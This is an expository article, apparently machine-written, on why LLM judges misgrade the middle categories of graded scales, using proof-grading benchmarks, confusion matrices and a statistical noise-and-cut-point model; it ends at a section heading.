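# Why LLM judges misgrade the middle categories of a graded scale

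## Graded scales, judges and three kinds of boundary error

People now often use large language models (LLMs) to mark students' answers, score the output of other models, rate search results and sort conversation transcripts. A model used this way is a *judge*. Many judges put each item into one of a few ordered categories, such as incorrect, partial, almost correct and correct, which together form a *graded scale*. The lowest and highest are the *end categories*, and the rest are *middle categories*. Each end category has one neighbour, while each middle category has two.

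People who check LLM judges often find that the judges grade clear cases correctly but get middling ones wrong. This could mean at least three things, which need not all be true: judges recognise middle categories less often than end categories, their errors are mostly off by a single step, and they misgrade borderline items.

### What a judge sees and what it returns

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge as a function of two inputs, the item and an instruction. The instruction contains the original question or task, the kind of verdict wanted, and any guidance the designer adds. This guidance may include a rubric (a written account of what the grader should look for, or of what each category requires), a reference answer (a known good answer to compare with), or both. The judge returns a verdict, sometimes with an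 explanation. For a single item, the verdict is usually a score or a category label.

How much the guidance helps depends on the task. In one test by Chen and colleagues, judges read 316 long pieces of model reasoning and decided whether the final answer was correct. A reference answer raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 40% to 80% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 60% to 89%, while a rubric alone helped neither much. But when GPT-5.2 ranked scientific surveys by their structure, a rubric raised its score from 42% to 72%, while reference material lowered it from 42% to 31%. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit, and judges with only a reference answer give low scores to correct answers that it omits.

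### Checking a judge

To check a judge, a researcher needs a *reference label* for each item, which is the category that counts as right, usually chosen by human experts. The judge should never see this label, though it may see the "reference answer", which is a different thing.

Plenty of studies skip this step. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, cite an analysis of language-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies with an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgment. Their own accuracy test is a good example of how slippery "reference" can get. Ten models, in 60 set-ups altogether, marked 600 answers as correct or incorrect and were right 96.5% of the time on average. But on 553 of those answers at least 90% of the set-ups agreed, and there the majority verdict itself became the reference label. People settled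 only the other 47. So for most items the figure measures how far one judge agrees with the rest. (All of them had the verified answer in front of them, which makes a shared mistake less likely, though not impossible.)

The full result of a check is a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts how often the judge assigns each category to items of each reference category. Here is an invented one for 200 answers.

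| Reference label | Judge: incorrect | Judge: partial | Judge: almost correct | Judge: correct | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 68 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 80 | 85% |
| Partial | 14 | 18 | 6 | 2 | 40 | 45% |
| Almost correct | 2 | 5 | 12 | 11 | 30 | 40% |
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 4 | 44 | 50 | 88% |

Rows are reference labels and columns are judge labels. The documentation for *sklearn.metrics.confusion_matrix*, in the Python library scikit-learn, uses the same convention and warns that other sources may arrange the axes differently. The axes are worth checking before reading any matrix, because swapping them makes a lenient judge look harsh.

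The *prevalence* of a category is the share of items that truly belong to it, which is 40% for incorrect and 15% for almost correct. *Recall* is the share of a category's items that the judge puts in that category, so for partial answers it is 18 out of 40. The judge makes 58 errors, of which 48 are *adjacent errors*, one category away from the reference label, and 10 are *distant errors*, two or more away. The judge also shows some *collapse to the ends*, which means giving middle items an end label. It grades 29 of the 70 middle answers as either incorrect or correct.

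Overall accuracy in this example is 71%, but it depends heavily on prevalence. If nine in ten test answers belonged to the two end categories, split equally between them, the same judge's accuracy would rise to 82% with the same recall in every row. For this reason, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the rows as proportions, that is, the chance of each judge label given the true category, which a researcher estimates from a sample that people have labelled. In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) recommend printing the matrix next to any single agreement score. The matrix also shows the direction of the errors, which an average error size doesn't show.

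### Three claims that come apart

Statistical models of graded scales usually assume a continuous quality underlying the categories, as in *Logistic Multidimensional Data Analysis for Ordinal Response Variables* (2024). A *cut point* is a place on that continuum where one category ends and the next begins, so four categories need three cut points. A borderline item lies near one of them. Cut points need not be evenly spaced. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a work on the statistics of LLM evaluation, points out that the step from 3 to 4 on a rating scale need not equal the step from 4 to 5.

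With cut points in hand, the three claims are:

- (a) Middle categories have lower recall than end categories.
- (b) Most errors are adjacent.
- (c) Errors concentrate on items whose quality lies near a cut point.

The confusion matrix records the first two kinds of error in its cells, but not the third, which concerns where items fall within their categories.

Suppose three judges grade 400 answers, 100 in each reference category. In each category, 80 answers are clear cases and 20 lie near a cut point. The *vocabulary judge* labels an answer correct if it contains the expected technical terms and incorrect otherwise. The *inward judge* grades answers in the middle categories perfectly, but gives answers in the end categories an end label only if their tone is confident, regardless of how close they are to a cut point. The *flipping judge* grades every clear case correctly but gives every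 borderline answer the end label farther from its true category. Each cell below counts the labels given, in the order incorrect, partial, almost correct, correct.

| Reference label | Vocabulary judge | Inward judge | Flipping judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 40, 60, 0, 0 | 80, 0, 0, 20 |
| Partial | 40, 0, 0, 60 | 0, 100, 0, 0 | 0, 80, 0, 20 |
| Almost correct | 60, 0, 0, 40 | 0, 0, 100, 0 | 20, 0, 80, 0 |
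| Correct | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 60, 40 | 20, 0, 0, 80 |

Counting up the errors gives this:

| Measure | Vocabulary judge | Inward judge | Flipping judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, end categories | 100% | 40% | 80% |
| Recall, middle categories | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Share of errors that are adjacent | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| Error rate near a cut point | 50% | 30% | 100% |
| Error rate elsewhere | 50% | 30% | 0% |
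| Only claim that holds | (a) | (b) | (c) |

Real judges are rarely this pure. A more ordinary version of the vocabulary judge would call partial answers incorrect and almost correct ones correct. Then (a) and (b) both hold, and (c) still fails, because the judge misgrades every middle answer, however clear a case it is. Something like this turns up in *Autorubric* (2026), which describes a framework for grading by rubric. On four graded criteria Gemini-3-Flash avoided the intermediate categories. It matched the reference label 44.4% of the time and came within one category of it 87.3% of the time, so roughly three quarters of its errors were adjacent. Someone who saw only those two percentages might well conclude that the model struggles with borderline cases, when an aversion to certain labels would give the same figures. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a study of judges for Russian-language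 text, likewise found that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o largely avoided the mid-scale rating. (On a scale with just one middle category, an error on a middle item is adjacent whatever caused it, so there claim (b) is close to empty.)

Real models can also behave like the inward judge. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), three models scored drawings from a clinical test on a scale of 0 to 5. Most of their errors were off by one point, and they clustered at the ends of the scale, where a true 0 became a 1 and a true 5 became a 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the top score to only 3 of the 100 drawings that deserved it.

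The flipping judge is contrived, but software can produce a milder form of it. Rao and Callison-Burch list three common ways to handle a judge that declines to give a verdict, including recording the refusal as a negative. If a judge declined on exactly the 80 borderline answers above and the software recorded each refusal as "incorrect", 60 of those labels would be wrong, and 40 of those 60 would be distant errors.

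Usually, though, (c) does come with (b). In *Expected Classification Accuracy*, Rudner (2005) calculated how often a ten-item school reading test would put pupils in the wrong one of five levels, assuming that observed scores scatter around true ones. About 19% of pupils would be misplaced, all of them in a neighbouring level, to the precision of the published table.

A one-step error does not imply that the item was near a boundary. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes "boundary ambiguity" as misclassification near the boundary between two categories, but measures it by counting all one-step errors. That count includes every error of the inward judge, although this judge errs just as often on clear cases as on borderline ones. The paper does offer some evidence linking one-step errors to blurred boundaries. Two human annotators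 ranked four tasks by how blurred the category boundaries felt, and the ranking matched the tasks' order by share of one-step human errors. But this comparison covers only four tasks, and it does not establish whether the misgraded items within a task are the borderline ones.

Testing (c) directly requires a position for each item as well as a category. Averaging ratings from many people is one way to get the position. For their rating experiments, Vaugrante and Hagendorff collected 10 human ratings per sentence for sentiment and 15 for toxicity, on a scale of 1 to 7. An average of 3.4 locates a sentence more precisely than a 3 alone, so one can compute its distance from a cut point.

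### Scales that mix several qualities

All of this assumes that a single quality underlies the categories, which is clearly true of some scales. Slides on the website of Stata, a maker of statistics software, distinguish grouped measurements, such as age bands, from assessed categories, such as degrees of agreement, which may or may not reflect a continuous variable. LLM judges nearly always work with assessed categories.

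Researchers often test automatic graders on SciEntsBank, a collection of students' short answers to science questions. SemEval's *The Joint Student Response Analysis and RTE-8 Challenge*, the call for a 2013 competition built on such answers, listed five labels: correct, partially correct, contradictory, irrelevant, and not in the domain. The organisers chose meaningful labels over numerical scores so that tutoring software could tell what was wrong with an answer. It is hard to say whether an answer that states the opposite of the truth is better or worse than one that misses the question, so the labels are hard to treat as a scale, even though they appear to run from best to worst.

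This ambiguity affects whether an error counts as adjacent or distant. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had Qwen 2.5-72B assign these labels and found that it frequently marked irrelevant answers as partially correct. In the order of the SemEval list, that is a distant error, two steps up. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had three models score 996 of the answers on five qualities, including concept coverage and relevance, and averaged the results. Those averages place irrelevant answers just below partially correct ones and above contradictory ones, which makes the same error adjacent. This order is not very firm either. The gap between irrelevant and contradictory answers was 0.52 points (on a scale of 0 to 4) with DeepSeek and only 0.07 with GPT, and a different weighting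 of the five qualities might reverse it. Deng and colleagues regard the five labels as semantic categories rather than an ordinal scale, which seems right. For such a taxonomy, claim (a) has no clear middle to refer to, and claim (b) depends on the order in which someone chose to list the labels.

Search relevance is a subtler case. On a common scale from 0 to 3, as worded in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025), a passage earns 1 if it seems related to the query without answering it, 2 if it has some answer that may be unclear or buried, and 3 if it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer. These grades are ordered, but each boundary depends on a different test. The grading procedure in *Best in Tau@LLMJudge* (2024) first separates 2 and 3 from 0 and 1 with a yes-or-no decision on relevance, then separates 2 from 3 by exactness and coverage, and 0 from 1 by topic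 and context, so being near a cut point means something different at each cut.

Some label sets also contain a category that is off the scale. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of factual recall, compared two LLM graders on 4,160 responses. They agreed on 98.2% of them, and in most of the disagreements one grader chose "partially" or "other" while the second gave a definite label. "Partially" is a middle category, but "other" is off the scale, and so is a "cannot assess" verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch note that an agreement score that places "cannot assess" halfway between "met" and "unmet" simply assumes that it belongs there. Off-scale labels need to be counted separately before errors are sorted into adjacent and distant.

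Even when the scale is a real one, several mechanisms could cause poor recall in the middle categories. If a judge recognises worthless and complete mathematical proofs but misgrades those in between, that shows only claim (a). The judge's estimates of quality may be noisy, which causes the most errors near the cut points. Its estimates may be good, but its cut points may differ from the experts'. Or the experts may disagree about what "partial" means. These mechanisms call for different remedies, so we need to establish which one accounts for each claim.

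## Proof grading: strong at the ends, weak between

Mathematical proofs are a good test of the three claims because experts already grade them on a scale with several middle scores. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) reports that the great majority of solutions earn either 5 to 7 points, for an essentially correct solution, or 0 to 2, for an unsolved problem. A judge that could only tell solved from unsolved would therefore look fairly good on a typical set of contest solutions.

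### IMO-GradingBench

Luong and colleagues also released IMO-GradingBench, a test set with a larger share of middling proofs. It contains 1,000 proofs that Google's internal models wrote for 30 hard problems. Human experts marked each proof. Single-point differences in their marks are noisy, so the test groups the marks into four categories.

| Category | Human marks it covers | Mark that the judge's label converts to |
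|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 7 |
| Almost | 4 to 6 | 6 |
| Partial | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 0 | 0 |

The judge receives the problem, the proof and a one-sentence description of each category, but no reference solution or grading guidelines. It ends its reply with one of the four labels. The researchers report accuracy and average error. To calculate the error, they convert each label to the mark in the last column and take its distance from the human mark as a percentage of the seven points.

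| Judge | Accuracy | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3% | 30.2% |
| o4-mini | 47.3% | 25.2% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 50.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 52.5% | 20.5% |
| o3 | 54.0% | 20.2% |

(Even a judge that always chose the right category would have an average error of 3.9%, because the conversion turns human marks of 4 and 5 into a 6, and marks of 2 and 3 into a 1.)

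The two measures rank the judges differently. OpenAI's o3 chose the right category most often, but Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold), which Google used to reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 contest, had the smallest average error. The rankings can differ because the steps of the scale are so uneven. Confusing Almost with Partial can produce an error of five points, while confusing Correct with Almost may produce an error of only one, so the average error mostly reflects whether the judge put the proof in the right half of the scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro must sometimes have chosen the wrong half, because its mistakes averaged at least 3.3 points and a mistake within one half can be no larger than 3.

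All five judges date from 2025, but a test from October 2026, on different proofs, still found that models fell short of human graders. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, aiming for marks from 0 to 7. Two experts then independently marked the 48 resulting proofs. The experts agreed with each other at a quadratic weighted kappa (a chance-corrected agreement score that penalises large errors most) of 0.76, higher than any of the 20 models achieved against the expert marks. We need a confusion matrix to see where on the scale the models misgrade, because kappa combines all the disagreements into one number.

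### One confusion matrix, row by row

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a matrix for IMO-GradingBench. The paper describes a system that improves AI programs by rewriting their code, and proof grading was one of its tasks. As a baseline, the researchers ran ProofAutoGrader, a grading prompt by Luong and colleagues, on o4-mini. The prompt gave the judge more help than it had in the original test, including a reference solution and problem-specific guidelines on what earns credit. Its accuracy was 56.1%, against 47.3% for o4-mini without that help, although other differences between the two set-ups may account for part of the gap.

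Zhang and colleagues compare ProofAutoGrader with BetterGrader, the improved version that their system wrote, and the size of each category can be worked out from their results. The number of Almost proofs that the judge recognised rose from 13 to 43, which raised recall by 18.52 percentage points. Those 30 extra proofs are therefore 18.52% of the category, so it holds 162 proofs. The same arithmetic gives 238 Partial proofs. For Correct, a recall of 91.67% and a later drop of exactly 6.00 points fit a total of 300. That leaves 300 Incorrect proofs, and the overall accuracy implies that the judge graded about 226 of them correctly.

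| Reference label | Proofs | Judged rightly | Recall | Where the errors went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 300 | about 226 | 75% | about 74 to the three higher categories |
| Partial | 238 | 47 | 20% | 137 to Incorrect, 54 to Almost or Correct |
| Almost | 162 | 13 | 8% | 98 to Correct, 27 to Incorrect, 24 to Partial |
| Correct | 300 | 275 | 92% | 25 to the three lower categories |

Some of these cells are less certain than others. The 24 and the 54 come from subtraction, which assumes that every reply contained a valid grade. The Incorrect row is approximate because the reported gain in accuracy (4.06 points) is not quite what exactly 1,000 proofs would give. The totals are also hard to reconcile with Luong and colleagues' statement that the four categories are roughly equal in size, since the two end categories match but Almost is little more than half as large as either.

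None of this uncertainty affects claim (a), that middle categories have lower recall than end categories. The judge recognised 84% of the proofs in the end categories and 15% of those in the middle. Picking one of the four labels at random would be right about 25% of the time in every category, so the judge did worse than chance on both middle categories. Its estimates of quality must have been informative, because it did so well on the ends, but something kept it from using the middle labels. It gave an end label to at least 262 of the 400 middle proofs, which is a very pronounced collapse to the ends.

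Overall accuracy hides nearly all of the weakness in the middle categories. A judge that graded every proof in the end categories correctly and every proof in the middle ones wrongly would score 60% on this test set, higher than ProofAutoGrader and all five judges in the original test. BetterGrader, which gives up some recall on Correct for more in the middle categories, scores 60.1%.

An average over many proofs would also hide the problem. ProofAutoGrader usually gives about a point too many when it grades an Almost proof as Correct, and about a point too few when it grades a Partial proof as Incorrect. In an earlier test, Luong and colleagues used the same prompt to have Gemini 2.5 Pro mark 840 proofs by 14 public models. Its average marks for the models correlated with the human averages at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. As the paper points out, averaging over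 30 problems smooths out errors on single proofs. Errors in opposite directions also cancel.

The most common confusion in that earlier test was between Incorrect and Partial. Those two categories also produced the largest block of errors (137) in the table above. Confusion at the top of the scale may have been less common because fewer proofs belonged there. The public models solved few of the advanced problems, so the 840 proofs probably included more failed attempts than nearly complete solutions.

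### Errors that skip a category

Most of ProofAutoGrader's errors on the 1,000 proofs were adjacent, as claim (b) requires. The judge made about 439 errors. It called 98 Almost proofs Correct, 24 Almost proofs Partial and 137 Partial proofs Incorrect, so at least 59% of its errors were one step off. The share could be as high as 94%, depending on how many of the remaining errors were also one step off.

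But the grader marked 27 Almost proofs Incorrect, two categories too low. These make up nearly one in five of the errors on that category, and the mistake is strange because experts consider such proofs close to complete. Luong and colleagues describe a case from the earlier test that shows how it can happen. A model had solved a geometry problem in a way that neither the reference solution nor the grading guidelines covered. Its argument depended on a lemma that was false as stated because it omitted the condition that a certain segment must have a fixed slope. With that condition restored, the lemma follows immediately from a standard fact, and the rest of the solution is complete. The human grader gave it 6 points out of 7. ProofAutoGrader called the argument fundamentally flawed because all of it depended on a false lemma, and gave it 0.

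Both graders had found the same flaw but disagreed about how much it mattered. To mark an almost correct proof accurately, a grader has to find the error, work out what repairing it would take, and judge how much of the argument would survive the repair. Grading a flawless proof only requires checking for errors, and for a hopeless proof, finding them is mostly enough.

Graders can also move a Partial proof up two steps, to Correct. The self-improving system of Zhang and colleagues kept notes on the errors made by the graders it was revising. The notes for one round of evaluation list 11 Partial proofs marked Incorrect, 7 Incorrect proofs marked Partial, 5 Almost proofs marked Correct and 5 Partial proofs marked Correct. These numbers are small, and they describe an intermediate version of the grader, not ProofAutoGrader itself. Still, they suggest that some of the 54 Partial proofs graded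 too high in the table were marked Correct.

One feature of the test makes these errors look somewhat worse than they are. ProofAutoGrader may only award 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, whereas the human graders could use every mark. The 3.9% floor on the average error implies that between a third and two thirds of the middle proofs have a human mark of 2, 3, 4 or 5, for which the judge has no exact equivalent. A proof worth 4 points counts as Almost in the reference labels. If it earned the 4 because a major component lacks a proof, however, the judge's instructions expressly forbid a 6. The next option down is 1 point, which the instructions reserve for progress that the guidelines mention, and after that comes 0. So the judge could have followed its instructions faithfully and still have ended up two categories below the reference label. This might explain some of the 27 errors, and it is hard to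 say how many. (It wouldn't explain the geometry proof, to which the human grader gave exactly 6.)

### The same task with all eight marks

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, let the judge use the whole range. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to analyse each proof step by step, find all its errors and award 0 to 7 points, with a short phrase to define each mark (3 is "partial progress", 5 is "one small flaw"). In this single-turn test the judge had no reference solution. The researchers used two sets of proofs:

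- 385 solutions to the 2025 IMO and USA Mathematical Olympiad, by a dozen models, from the MathArena website, which publishes human marks for such solutions. So many had earned 0 that the researchers kept only about one zero in seven for this analysis.
- 90 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro to problems from the IMO Shortlist, the pool from which the contest draws. Human graders used four categories here, which the researchers converted to 1, 3, 5 and 7 points.

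On both sets, the judge overscored proofs with true marks of 0 to 4, often by several points. For proofs with true marks of 5 or more, its marks followed the human marks more closely.

Unlike ProofAutoGrader's grading, which was good at both ends of the scale and poor everywhere between, the grading here is good at the top end and in the upper middle marks but poor in a range that includes the bottom end. "Strong at the ends" therefore describes only half of this result. The strength at the top may come partly from the scale itself, since a generous judge can overscore a 6 by at most one point but a 1 by as many as six.

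Mahdavi and colleagues note that the judge would do well if it only had to separate correct proofs from the rest, with the cutoff at 5 points. They infer this from the shape of the confusion matrix and give no accuracy figure, but it fits the general pattern that judging whether a proof works is a different skill from judging how far a broken proof got. They suggest that judging progress is harder because it helps to know where an approach leads, and a judge that can solve the problem only by a different method doesn't know that.

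The judge's results are poor for exact marks. The researchers compared it with a rule that gives every proof the most common human mark in the set.

| Share of proofs | MathArena: judge | MathArena: commonest mark | Shortlist: judge | Shortlist: commonest mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one point of the human mark | 31.7% | 56% | 50.0% | 31% |
| Within two points | 48.6% | 65% | 68.9% | 68% |

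On the MathArena proofs, the judge did worse than a rule that ignores the proof's content. On the Shortlist, it clearly did better than the rule with a one-point tolerance but only matched it with a two-point tolerance. Its average error was 2.32 points on MathArena and 1.76 on the Shortlist. Giving every proof the mean human mark for its set would have lowered those errors to 1.87 and 1.68.

The judge put the proofs in a roughly sensible order but marked the weak ones far too high. Its marks correlated with the human marks at 0.67 and 0.60, whereas giving every proof the same mark would have produced no correlation.

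These figures also count against claim (b). Mahdavi and colleagues call the misclassifications predominantly adjacent, but their own rates rule that out for MathArena. If 31.7% of the marks fell within one point, exact hits included, then 68.3% missed by two points or more, which are distant errors on the eight-mark scale. About half of the marks missed by three or more. On the Shortlist, half of the marks missed by at least two points, so adjacent errors cannot have been the majority there either. Grouping the marks into four broad categories would turn some of these misses into adjacent errors or correct marks. For example, a mark of 3 for a proof worth 1 is two steps off on the eight-mark scale but correct on the four-category scale. Whether most errors are adjacent therefore depends on how finely the scale is divided as well as on the judge.

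### When the low end fails too

ProofAutoGrader marked Partial proofs down, while Gemini 2.5 Pro in the single-turn test marked similar proofs up. The most likely reason is that ProofAutoGrader had guidelines listing the specific results that earn partial credit, and instructions to give nothing for other progress. Without such a list, a judge has to decide whether plausible-looking algebra counts as progress, and it tends to grade generously.

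Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. Their experts marked 435 proofs by three models, covering 145 contest problems, on the scale of 0 to 7. Six judges then marked the proofs with and without a reference solution and a marking scheme, which lists what earns and loses points. Without either document, every judge was too generous, by an average of 0.9 points for o3 and 2.6 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts on 36.6% of proofs, close to its result in the MathArena test. With both documents, o3's average bias almost disappeared, and the share of its marks within one point of the experts' rose from 49.5% to 76.5%. Most of the improvement came from the marking scheme. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reference solution alone hardly helped.

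Without the two documents, o3 overscored the weakest proofs most, giving those worth 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. For proofs worth 5 to 7 points, its scores were 0.8 points lower than with the documents. So a judge without context can also pull scores at both ends towards the middle, somewhat like the inward judge of the previous section.

A smaller experiment in the same paper focuses on the low end of the scale. Ma and colleagues collected 72 proofs by two weak models, and about 70% of the proofs had earned no points. The table gives the share of marks within one point of the expert mark.

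| Judge | Problem and proof only | With reference solution and marking scheme |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.7% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.1% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4o | 5.6% | 26.4% |

Giving every proof a 0 would have scored at least 70%. None of the three judges reached that without the extra documents, and GPT-4o fell far short even with them. A strong judge that knows what deserves credit can easily grade hopeless proofs, but other judges can misgrade the lowest category most often.

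ProofAutoGrader had the documents and still missed about a quarter of the Incorrect proofs. In an example from Luong and colleagues, a model solving an inequality problem had established that A ≥ B and already had A ≥ C. It concluded that B ≥ C, which doesn't follow. The human grader gave the solution 0, but ProofAutoGrader checked the step and accepted it. Proofs by language models may be especially likely to cause such grading errors, since a failed attempt often has the layout and tone of a finished proof.

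ProofGrader, the best judge in the study by Ma and colleagues, takes the median of five o3 runs with both documents. It comes within one point of the experts on 77.7% of proofs, and its larger errors are split almost evenly, 12.2% too low and 10.8% too high. The researchers examined 50 cases where at least two of the five runs were off by two points or more. When ProofGrader gave too much credit, the proof had often copied the structure of the marking scheme or used impressive machinery around a false central claim, and the judge had treated a fatal error as a small gap in the justification.

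When it gave too little, it had typically done one of these:

- punished an early slip in a proof that was otherwise correct
- subtracted points twice for the same flaw
- demanded a justification for steps too small to need one

These errors all affect proofs that are mostly right, so they matter more for Almost than for Partial. As with the geometry proof, the judge finds a real or supposed flaw and gives it too much weight. Low marks for Partial proofs seem to have a different cause, at least with ProofAutoGrader. According to Luong and colleagues, it has trouble recognising kinds of progress that the guidelines don't cover.

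### Are the misgraded proofs borderline?

Claim (c), that errors concentrate near cut points, is harder to assess because none of these results include each proof's distance from a cut point. But the confusion matrix limits how far the claim can hold. ProofAutoGrader misgraded 149 of the 162 Almost proofs. Suppose half of the 162 lie near a cut point and the judge misgraded all 81 of those. It must then have misgraded 68 of the other 81, an error rate of 84% on proofs well inside the category. The same assumption gives 61% for Partial. Under this assumption, the judge misgraded most of the clear cases in both middle categories.

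A defender of (c) could argue that far more than half of these proofs are borderline. That could be true, because the Almost category covers only 4, 5 and 6 points. A 4 is next to Partial and a 6 is next to Correct, so only proofs with 5 points are not next to another category. The human marks in IMO-GradingBench would allow a rough test of this. If borderline quality were the main cause of the misgrading, a judge should grade proofs with 5 points as Almost noticeably more often than proofs with 4 or 6.

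## Noise near a cut point: why two neighbours are worse than one

The prediction about proofs worth 5 points assumes that a judge's estimate of quality is roughly right but off by a small random amount. The error changes the label only if a cut point is close enough for the estimate to cross it, and an item in a middle category has a cut point on each side.

### The model

Let *x* be an item's underlying quality. The judge's estimate is *x* plus normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. The judge then applies the cut points used for the reference labels, so it is neither lenient nor harsh.

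Noise here includes a judge's consistent quirks as well as changes from one run to the next. A judge may underrate answers with spelling mistakes every time, but across a large and varied set of items, many such quirks scatter its estimates around the true values much as run-to-run changes do.

Take a middle category that runs from cut point *a* to cut point *b*. Write Φ(z) for the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The chance of a correct label is then

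P(correct) = Φ((*b* − *x*)/*s*) − Φ((*a* − *x*)/*s*).

The lowest category has only an upper cut point *c*, so the chance of a correct label is Φ((*c* − *x*)/*s*). Noise that lowers the estimate of an item in this category can't cause a wrong label, because there is no lower label to give. Similarly, the highest category has only a lower cut point, so only noise that lowers the estimate can cause a wrong label there.

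With categories of width 1 and *s* = 0.4, the chance of a correct label depends on an item's position like this:

| Distance from the nearest cut point | Item in an end category | Item in a middle category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 73% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 79% |
| 1 | 99% | no such items |

Right at a cut point, the judge misgrades items in middle and end categories at almost the same rate. The difference grows further from the cut point. Even at the exact centre of a middle category, where errors are least likely, the judge misgrades one item in five, because both cut points are only 1.25 standard deviations away.

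A category's recall is an average over all its items, assumed here to be spread evenly across its width *w*. Noise carries an item over a cut point at distance *t* with probability 1 − Φ(*t*/*s*). The average of this probability for *t* between 0 and *w* is *s*/*w* times the area under the curve 1 − Φ(*u*) from *u* = 0 to *u* = *w*/*s*. When *s* is small compared with *w*, that area is close to 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so each cut point lowers a category's recall by about 0.4 *s*/*w*. A middle category loses twice as much recall as an end category of the same width because it has two cut points instead of one.

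In the example each cut point costs 15.9 percentage points, so recall is 84% in the end categories and 68% in the middle ones. For 1,000 items in each of four categories, the expected confusion matrix is:

| Reference label | Judge: incorrect | Judge: partial | Judge: almost correct | Judge: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 841 | 158 | 1 | 0 |
| Partial | 159 | 682 | 158 | 1 |
| Almost correct | 1 | 158 | 682 | 159 |
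| Correct | 0 | 1 | 158 | 841 |

Only about one error in 300 is distant, because the noise would have to move an item across a whole category.

All three claims hold here, though errors are less concentrated near the cut points in a middle category than in an end category. In an end category, the half of the items nearest the cut point accounts for 88% of the errors. In a middle category, the half nearest to either cut point accounts for only 62%, because with this much noise even the items farthest from the cut points have a real chance of being misgraded.

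### What widens the gap

In this model, if every category has the same width, recall falls short of 100% by exactly twice as much in the middle categories as in the end ones, however large the noise. A judge with 90% recall at the ends should therefore have 80% in the middle. A larger gap would mean the categories also differ in some way other than their number of neighbours.

| Change to the example | Recall, end categories | Recall, middle categories |
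|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Middle categories half as wide | 84% | 44% |
| Half of the end items far beyond the last cut point | 92% | 68% |
| Both of these | 92% | 44% |
| Noise twice as large for middle items | 84% | 44% |

Middle categories are often narrow, since "almost correct" usually describes a smaller range of answers than "incorrect" does. Items in the end categories often lie far from any cut point. For example, a blank answer is so clearly incorrect that no plausible amount of noise would cause a judge to grade it as partially correct.

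Halving the width has the same effect on recall as doubling the noise, because recall depends only on the ratio *s*/*w*. This makes it hard to tell from a confusion matrix whether a category is narrow or its items are hard to assess. For proofs, the second explanation is quite plausible, because judging a repair takes extra work.

### The same model in statistics

Statisticians have used this structure for decades. McKelvey and Zavoina (1975) developed a regression model for outcomes recorded only as ordered categories and illustrated it with congressional votes on the 1965 Medicare bill. They modelled which category people end up in, whereas a judge model has to account for mistakes, but the arithmetic of noise and cut points is the same.

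In educational testing, the usual version is Samejima's graded response model of 1969. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied it to seven LLM judges. They write the chance that a judge gives at least score *k* to an item of quality θ as

P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β*ₖ*))).

Here β*ₖ* is a cut point, and α measures how sharply the judge separates items on either side of it. A larger α means less noise (roughly, *s* = 1.7/α). The formula uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one, which makes little practical difference. *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining the labels of several judges, also uses this model and gives each judge its own α and its own cut points. A judge with *K* labels then has *K* numbers to estimate, while a full confusion matrix has *K*² cells. The model therefore needs less labelled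 data, but it cannot represent every pattern of error.

Choi and colleagues also report the share of variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between items rather than measurement error. Following a convention in psychological testing, they accept a judge if this share is above 70%. In the example above it is 89%, assuming four equally wide categories with items spread evenly over them. A judge can therefore be well above the threshold and still misgrade a third of the middle items. At exactly 70%, recall under the model is 73% in the end categories and 46% in the middle ones.

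Repeated runs show one part of the noise directly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports five runs on the same material of Jev, a model that returns a probability that an answer meets a rubric criterion. On a set of chemistry answers, about 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, and every change involved a case whose average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5, the cut point where the verdict flips. This is nearly inevitable, because a small change in probability can only flip a verdict that was already near the cut point. That cut point is Jev's own, and may not be where an expert would draw it. An LLM judge called Luna was less consistent in the same study, and gave the same grade both times on 71 of 82 cases.

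### Why people identify extremes best

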